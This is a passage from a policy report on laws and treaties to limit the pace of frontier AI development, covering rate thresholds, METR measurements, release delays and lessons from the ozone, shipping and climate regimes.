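| Claude Opus 4.6 (152) to Mythos Preview (161) | 9 | 61 | 53.9 |

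Anthropic made the same gain in 134 days that had once taken it 357 days, which is 2.66 times the baseline pace. The comparison with Opus 4.6 gives 3.29 times that pace, but it covers only two months, so it doesn't count under the three-month rule. By either measure, Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, which would have required a score of about 175 instead of 161.

This result is fairly robust. If each of the four scores in the main comparison were off by up to two points, the ratio could be anywhere from 1.6 to 4.4, still below five. With a threshold of double the trend, the result would be much less robust, because the same errors could put the model on either side of the threshold.

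The larger problem is that a company could progress four times as fast as the trend for years without crossing the threshold. Each year it would gain three extra years of progress, three times the amount the paper used to show that the companies' thresholds match. A law could avoid this by counting the extra progress and imposing duties once a company has gained one extra year, however long that takes. By that measure, Anthropic gained about 0.6 of a year between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

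The paper also acknowledges that the test measures past progress. Anthropic's researchers made the measured gain before they had Mythos Preview to help them, so the next gain may come faster. The paper treats this as a reason for companies to accept the threshold as a minimum. The test's delay also means officials would learn of an acceleration only after the model that could continue it existed.

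### How well anyone can measure the rate

The reanalysis of METR's data showed that a trend is easier to measure than a level. The trend is reliable because it covers many models over several years. A rule about speed would lose that reliability if it had to trigger quickly, because it would have to use two models a few months apart.

Suppose time horizons really double every 3.6 months, and each measurement can be 20% too high or too low. After three months, the measured doubling time could be anything from 2 to 12 months. After a year, the range would narrow to between 3.1 and 4.4 months, but by then time horizons would have grown tenfold. A regulator that waits for a reliable rate therefore brings back part of the lag that the rule was supposed to remove.

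#### The index and the baseline

The verdict also depends on what the regulator measures and what it compares the result with. The figures below compare the latest doubling time for METR's time horizons with two earlier METR estimates.

| Measure | Baseline | Pace compared with baseline | At least double? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the ECI, to Mythos Preview | Claude models of 2024 and early 2025 | 2.7 times | Yes |
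| METR's time horizons, November 2026 | Seven-month doubling, from the 2025 paper | 1.9 times | Almost |
| METR's time horizons, November 2026 | 131-day doubling since 2023, from January 2026 | 1.2 times | No |
| METR's study of Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Anthropic a year earlier | About 2 times | On the line |
| Google DeepMind's internal index, October 2026 | Its own past trend | About 1 time | No |

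None of these comes near five times the baseline. If the threshold were double the baseline, the two rows on time horizons would lead to different conclusions about whether it had been crossed, even though the latest figure is the same. Both sides of a lawsuit could therefore cite METR. Commentators also use different figures. Noahpinion's *should we pace ai self improvement* gives a doubling time of seven months, which implies progress about half as fast as METR's latest estimate.

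The scale also matters, because a quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows by a larger amount each time. If time horizons doubled every seven months, the number of hours they gained each month would be five times as high after about 16 months. A law that measured growth in hours would therefore apply even though the doubling time had not changed. Anterola and colleagues avoid this by using logarithms for any index that grows exponentially, and a statute would have to specify the same.

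#### AI's share of the research

Companies also publish figures on how much of their research AI does. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models.

Claude's share of the work is different from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. To make research five times as fast, Claude would have to do 80% of the work instantly. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because Claude's work takes time and experiments still need chips. WPXI reports that METR estimates Anthropic is improving its models'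 ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that METR's researchers attribute much of this to AI.

Google's figures and statements are harder to reconcile. Freedom Bunker quotes Logan Kilpatrick of Google as seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement" in September 2026. But in October the company reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of Google's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computation and organisational investment. At the end of November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

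Both of the later statements could be true. AI may do much of the work while the remaining problems get harder, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Kavukcuoglu may also have meant gains that came after the October report. But a regulator might have ordered a slowdown based on the interview, even though it would have found no reason to act in the October report.

The Argon score raises the question of whether the cause of faster progress should matter. Anthropic's threshold requires automation to be a plausible cause, so a jump from buying more chips would not count. Anterola and colleagues suggest that faster progress may justify extra safeguards whatever its cause, since defenders have less time to adapt either way. A law that ignored the cause would be easier to enforce because nobody would have to prove how much of the gain came from AI.

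#### Progress inside companies

Outsiders usually know when a company releases a model but not when its researchers started using it. Suppose Heron's developer makes a gain in 134 days that is just large enough to cross the five-times threshold. If it holds back the release until day 268, its measured pace falls by half, even though its researchers had the model throughout the delay. The paper notes that companies could delay releases in this way and suggests outside audits.

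The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would help most here, since CAISI could ask about unreleased models. But the bill adds this power to the testing agreements between companies and the government, and a company can decline to sign one. A law that limits pace would need to require companies to report the date they first use each new frontier model internally.

### Who gains from a slower pace

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, thinks the companies should slow down on their own if they are worried. In a September post reproduced in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He argued that the two companies lead the field, that the risk of lawsuits already gives them a reason to be careful, and that demanding their preferred rules first would look like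 a bid for regulatory capture. He also said METR was too close to Anthropic's investors and staff to be independent. Sacks repeated the accusation of regulatory capture after Amodei's November essay, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026).

He is right that a company can slow down without a law, as Anthropic's delay shows. But the delay also shows why a company might want a law to bind its rivals. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

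Companies could agree to slow down together, but competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. In *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) treat this risk as serious enough to need legal advice. Amodei conceded in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A statute would solve this problem, because each company would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its rivals.

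The accusation of regulatory capture fits some parts of the November plan better than others. Amodei wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed the AI rules. A company looking for protection would probably ask for the opposite. But Anthropic's earlier draft bill would have overridden some state laws, so Congress should judge the legal text rather than the essay.

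Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that large companies can afford "armies of lawyers" and would end up writing the rules. A waiting period is less open to this objection because it mainly restricts the leading companies and lets others catch up. A limit on each company's rate of improvement could do the reverse, restricting companies that are behind. A newcomer that went from 110 to 152 on the ECI in six months would be improving at 5.1 times the baseline pace and would cross the paper's threshold while still nine points behind Mythos Preview. Regulators could avoid punishing newcomers by counting only progress beyond the best existing model.

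### Foreign competitors

A US limit would not bind Chinese developers, and Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. In the milder case in the table of waiting periods, a 90-day wait delays each generation by one month, which adds up to two to three months a year. That would erase a six-month lead in less than three years if Chinese companies kept their present pace.

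Amodei's answer is to slow Chinese developers too, by restricting their access to advanced chips and protecting American models against theft and unauthorised distillation. Thezvi agrees that there are other ways to restrain China. He also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, particularly because a company that can catch up with the frontier may not be able to push it much further. If he is right, slowing the American frontier would also slow the companies that follow it. The argument for waiting is weaker if Chinese developers can take the lead and keep advancing at full speed.

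### Whether a wait is long enough

Some critics think a limit on pace does too little. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams, has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently. A rule that delays such a system by a few months is of little use to people who believe nobody could control it. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely.

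But a 90-day wait looks short even by Amodei's own standard. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to improve alignment. With a delay of one month per generation, it would take 12 generations to gain a year. Even if each new model made research four times as fast as the last one did, it would take five or six generations.

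## How do international expert assessments become binding commitments?

A national limit on AI development does not bind developers abroad, so some people who want limits favor a treaty. Governments already sponsor two international assessments of what AI can do and what harm it might cause. Neither can oblige anyone to act, and no treaty attaches duties to their findings. Governments have tied duties to expert assessments for other problems, including ozone depletion and pollution from ships, but even the fastest of those procedures is slow compared with the pace of AI development.

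### The International AI Safety Report

According to the UK government, 30 nations agreed at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to support an independent international report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. An interim version came out in May 2024 and the first full International AI Safety Report in January 2025. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say.

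The 2026 edition states that it "does not make specific policy recommendations", and its advisory panel does not endorse any regulatory approach. A government therefore makes no commitment by nominating an expert, even if it agrees with the whole report.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they were adding shorter "Key Updates" because the yearly International AI Safety Report was too slow. The first came out on 15 October 2025 and the second on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

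The evidence in both full reports was fairly recent when they were published. The writers finished the first in December 2024, a month before it came out, according to Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents pursuing a goal* (2025). In the intervening month, OpenAI shared test results for its o3 model. Bengio noted that o3 did far better than any earlier model on several of the hardest tests, including one that he and many other experts had thought out of reach. The second report appeared on 3 February 2026 and used evidence published before December 2025, so its newest evidence was at least two months old.

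Most of the ageing happens after publication. By December 2026, the newest evidence in the second report was a year old.

### The UN's scientific panel

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, without a vote. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity and produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. They can also write briefs on particular themes, but cannot cover military AI.

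The panel's first output, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), was released on 1 July 2026. The report includes benchmark scores up to May and cites data from 28 May, so its newest evidence was about five weeks old, although many of the studies it cites date from 2025 or earlier. It cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. By November, METR's estimate was 3.6 months, below that range. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations.

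The panel presents its work to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and others that lasts two days at most. The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The resolution provides for only one written result, a summary by the two co-chairs. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement from 2024. If everything goes to plan, governments will have shared understandings but no legal duty about ten months after the preliminary report.

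On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to develop a "principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, with independent oversight (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). He suggested starting with common safety standards, a system for assessing risks and minimum requirements for oversight (Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*). In September he had asked for something closer to a capability trigger, saying that governments need to identify when more powerful systems may require stronger safeguards (Business Standard's *UN chief urges AI rivals to cooperate, warns against 'race on safety'*).

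Guterres cannot make this happen, and his term ends on 31 December. The United States is the largest obstacle. According to the Inquirer, its representative told the General Assembly that the country "will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and objected to how the UN had chosen the panel. A framework of broad principles might win wider support, but it would not settle who decides when a model has become too dangerous.

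### The ozone treaty: a vote that binds everyone

These two bodies lack legal power, but this limits them less than it seems. The scientists who assess the ozone layer can't bind anyone either, but a treaty requires governments to consider their findings and gives governments a quick way to act on them.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of chemicals that destroy ozone. Articles 2 and 6 set out how the parties can tighten its limits:

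1. At least every four years, the parties review the limits using reports from expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the available technology and its costs.
2. A party that wants a tighter limit proposes an *adjustment*. The treaty's secretariat sends it to all parties at least six months before they meet.
3. The parties try to agree by consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the adjustment, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.
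4. The adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. It takes effect six months after official notice, unless the parties choose another date. Nobody has to ratify it.

In late 1991, the scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning over the middle latitudes in spring and summer, and not only over Antarctica. Thirteen months later, in Copenhagen, the parties moved the end of CFC production in industrialised countries from 2000 to 1996, with a 75% cut by January 1994. The adjustment took effect in September 1993. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued the matching American rule that December, three weeks before the cut applied. The first tighter limit thus applied just over two years after the assessment, and the ban two years after that.

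This procedure works only for chemicals that the treaty already controls. To add a new one, the parties must amend the treaty, and the amendment binds only states that ratify it. In 2016, they added HFCs, which had replaced CFCs in refrigerators but are powerful greenhouse gases. The United States ratified that amendment six years later.

An AI treaty could have the same weakness. If it limited only training compute, the parties might lower that limit within a year but need a full amendment to add a capability test. The drafters could avoid this by including both compute and capability limits from the start, even if they left the capability limit blank until a good enough test existed.

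### Shipping: silence counts as consent

Governments that negotiate shipping rules at the International Maritime Organization (IMO) have seen how long ratification can delay an update. Under their 1960 convention on safety at sea, an amendment needed express acceptance from two-thirds of the parties. They adopted several sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to enter into force. Few governments objected to the amendments, but most had not completed the paperwork to accept them.

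Later treaties therefore reversed the default, so that silence counts as acceptance. Under MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, the IMO circulates a proposed change to the technical annexes for at least six months, and two-thirds of the parties voting must then adopt it. After at least ten more months, the change counts as accepted unless objections come from a third of the parties or from parties whose combined merchant fleets make up half the world's tonnage. It enters into force six months later. A state can still opt out by declaring in time that it does not accept the change.

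The energy efficiency rules for new ships show how long it takes to turn an expert assessment into a binding commitment. In spring 2009, experts working for the International Maritime Organization (IMO) estimated that shipping caused 3.3% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and found that better design and operation could greatly reduce those emissions. Parties to the IMO's treaty on ship pollution adopted an efficiency standard in July 2011, by 49 votes to 5. It applied from January 2013, three years and nine months after the study, though governments could exempt new ships for up to four more years.

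The standard also included scheduled increases. From 2015, new ships had to be about 10% more efficient than the baseline, rising to 20% from 2020 and 30% from 2025, with reviews of the technology along the way. In 2020 the parties brought the last step forward to 2022 for several types of ship. Ship design progresses slowly enough for such a schedule. A fixed schedule in an AI treaty would depend on a prediction of how quickly training methods will improve, and recent forecasts give little reason to trust such a prediction.

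A government's silence counts as consent to a rule only after a vote on that rule, and the vote can fail. In October 2025, under heavy pressure from the United States, governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone by a year their decision on charging ships for greenhouse gas emissions.

### Climate: each state sets its own target

The Paris Agreement of 2015 leaves much more to each government. Every party must submit a climate target every five years and pursue measures aimed at meeting it, but other states cannot set that target by vote. Each new target should go further than the last. The parties also take stock of their collective progress every five years, partly on the basis of reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the result "shall inform" their next targets. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice advised that states must aim for their highest possible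 ambition, so their choice of target is not completely free.

The IPCC finished its latest full assessment in March 2023. The parties to the Paris Agreement took stock that December and had to submit new targets by 10 February 2025, just under two years after the assessment. Only about a dozen of the 195 parties met the deadline. The IPCC had stopped accepting new studies for its volume on physical science in January 2021, so the evidence in that volume was already at least two years old when the full assessment was finished.

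A national law can give such findings more force. In October 2018, the IPCC published a special report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. The British government asked its climate advisers what the report meant for the country, then moved to change its 2050 target from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero. Parliament approved the new target, which became law in June 2019, less than nine months after the report. This was much faster than the ozone treaty, but the target bound only one country, where an existing act already let ministers change it.

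| Treaty | Assessment | Decision | First duty | Time from assessment to duty | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, faster end to CFCs | Late 1991 | November 1992 | January 1994 | Just over 2 years | Every party in the group, even if it voted no |
| MARPOL, efficiency of new ships | Spring 2009 | July 2011 | January 2013 | 3 years 9 months | Every party that did not opt out |
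| Paris Agreement, new national targets | March 2023 | December 2023 | February 2025 | Just under 2 years | Every party had to submit a target, but chose its own |

### What would carry over to AI

#### Few producers

When governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. AI is at least as concentrated. According to the United Nations' preliminary report, American and Chinese companies develop almost all leading general-purpose models. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. A treaty between the two countries could therefore cover most frontier AI development.

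The same concentration makes it hard to choose a voting rule. If an AI treaty copied the shipping rule but counted computing power instead of tonnage, the United States could block any update alone. If every country had one vote, more than a hundred states without a frontier developer could tighten the limits on the two countries that matter most, and neither would be likely to join. The Montreal solution of two separate majorities doesn't help much either, because a majority of two producing countries means both, so each would have a veto.

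An opt-out like the one in MARPOL would weaken AI rules more than it weakens shipping rules. If one small shipping nation declines a new standard, the rest of the world's fleet still has to comply, but if the United States declined an AI limit, most of the best-equipped developers would not be bound by it.

The Montreal Protocol gave states a reason to join by restricting trade with countries outside it. Members of an AI treaty could similarly refuse to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out, as long as the governments that host the dominant suppliers were members. The preliminary report describes several steps in the chip supply chain where one company has at least 80% of the world market. One such company is ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

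#### Something to count

Inspectors can measure CFCs by weight and test the sulphur content of a ship's fuel, but AI capability has no comparable unit. According to the preliminary report, government experts mostly receive the test data that companies choose to share.

The ozone treaty offers one useful idea, which is to multiply the weight of each chemical by a factor for how much ozone it destroys. Halon-1301, once common in fire extinguishers, has a factor of 10, so one tonne of it counts as much as ten tonnes of CFC-11. The parties can change these factors by the same quick vote they use to change limits.

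An AI treaty could treat training methods the same way. Kestrel's new method needs 8 × 10^24 FLOP to achieve what older methods did with 10^26. If each operation under the new method counted 12.5 times, Kestrel would count as a 10^26 model. A weak model trained with the old method would keep its lower count, which would avoid the main drawback of lowering the threshold for everyone.

However, inspectors would have to know which method a developer had used, and developers guard their methods closely. Chemists can measure a chemical's effect on ozone once and rely on the result for years, but a training method may save a lot of computation on programming and very little on biology, and the saving may change with the size of the model. The factor would be a rough average, and any developer it pushed over the limit could challenge it.

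#### Something else to sell

Chemical companies could give up CFCs because they had, or expected to have, other products to sell to the same customers. Shipowners can buy cleaner fuel or more efficient engines. A company that had to stop training frontier models could still sell its existing ones, which would be enough for most customers, but it would give up the product it expects to earn the most from. It would therefore probably resist a limit more strongly than the chemical companies did.

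AI developers can replace a very large training run with a small one that uses a better method. Unfortunately, this avoids a limit on compute without reducing the danger. The limit also gives researchers a stronger reason to look for such methods.

#### Speed

An ozone adjustment normally takes at least 12 months from formal proposal to taking effect, and a MARPOL amendment at least 22. At METR's latest doubling time, time horizons would grow about tenfold in 12 months and about 70-fold in 22. At the slower seven-month doubling time from METR's 2025 paper, they would still grow more than threefold in 12 months and almost ninefold in 22. A review every four or five years, as under the Montreal Protocol or the Paris Agreement, would be far too infrequent.

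Negotiators of an AI treaty would not have to copy these periods. Chemical plants and shipyards need years to change their equipment, so it made sense to give them notice. An AI developer can stop a training run within a day, or cancel one it hasn't started. A treaty could therefore bring a lower compute limit into force within weeks, once governments had a system for checking compliance. Building that system would take much longer, and the work would have to begin before anyone needed the limit.

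### AI treaties with adjustable limits

Several researchers have drafted or outlined treaties that include a way to change their own limits. No government has signed any of them.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that could stop any training run above a set amount of compute. Governments would enforce the limit through changes to the chips, a worldwide chip registry, and controls on chip production and exports. An expert panel would lower the limit when a model reached a given level on a broad set of capability tests with less compute than the previous record. The paper rejects capability tests as the trigger for a pause because they can't detect dangers that nobody has thought to test for.

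Suppose the aim is to prevent models as strong as those that once took 10^26 FLOP to train. Because tests are imprecise, the paper recommends a substantial safety margin, so the parties set the limit ten times lower, at 10^25. This margin protects people only against efficiency improvements of less than tenfold. Kestrel reaches the same strength with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, so it is legal. After evaluators test it, the panel restores the tenfold margin by lowering the limit to 8 × 10^23. That would prevent the next model of this kind, but Kestrel would already exist.

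Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise the limit quickly, and cite the European Commission's power to change its compute threshold as an example. The Commission appears not to have used that power, which suggests that a treaty should also set a deadline for the panel's decision. The choice of hardware also affects how easily the limit can be revised. A limit built permanently into a chip would be hard to lower after the chip was sold, but a chip that needed a new licence every few months, one of the paper's other options, could receive the new limit with its next licence.

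Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of the compute used to train GPT-4. A technical body could revise the limit as methods improved. The draft would also restrict research that makes AI training more efficient, because otherwise the limit would have to keep falling until it covered ordinary computers.

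Restricting research would make the limit go out of date more slowly, but policing research would be much harder than counting chips. A new training method can fit in a short document, and inspectors would have to read researchers' work to find it. Such a rule would also stop useful research, including work that makes AI cheaper for people in poor countries.

Letting experts lower a limit raises the same accountability question as in national law, but the stakes are higher because one decision could shut down most of a country's AI industry. Few governments would give that power to a panel they did not control. A treaty could let the panel's decision take effect at once but lapse after 60 days unless the parties confirmed it. The panel could then respond quickly to a model like Kestrel, and governments would still decide whether the lower limit stayed in place.

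Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a conditional pause in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Above a compute threshold, developers would need to pass audits of their models, security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. Like other if-then commitments, this requires less of governments that doubt the danger. It could also be the fastest of these designs, because the institutes would apply an existing duty to one developer instead of changing a limit for everyone.

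But it relies heavily on tests that are weakest at showing that a model is safe. The treaty would have to specify whether a developer may continue when the results are unclear, and institutes might interpret the same results differently. For example, American evaluators might conclude that a Chinese model could help someone build a biological weapon, while Chinese evaluators disagree. Each country could protect its own companies if a pause required both institutes to agree, or hold back its rival if it required only one.

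The parties could reduce that temptation by making any pause apply to both countries. An American finding against a Chinese model would then stop all training above the threshold in both countries for, say, 30 days. A country would have less reason to invent a danger if its own developers had to stop too. The rule would still favour whichever country could make more progress below the threshold during the pause.
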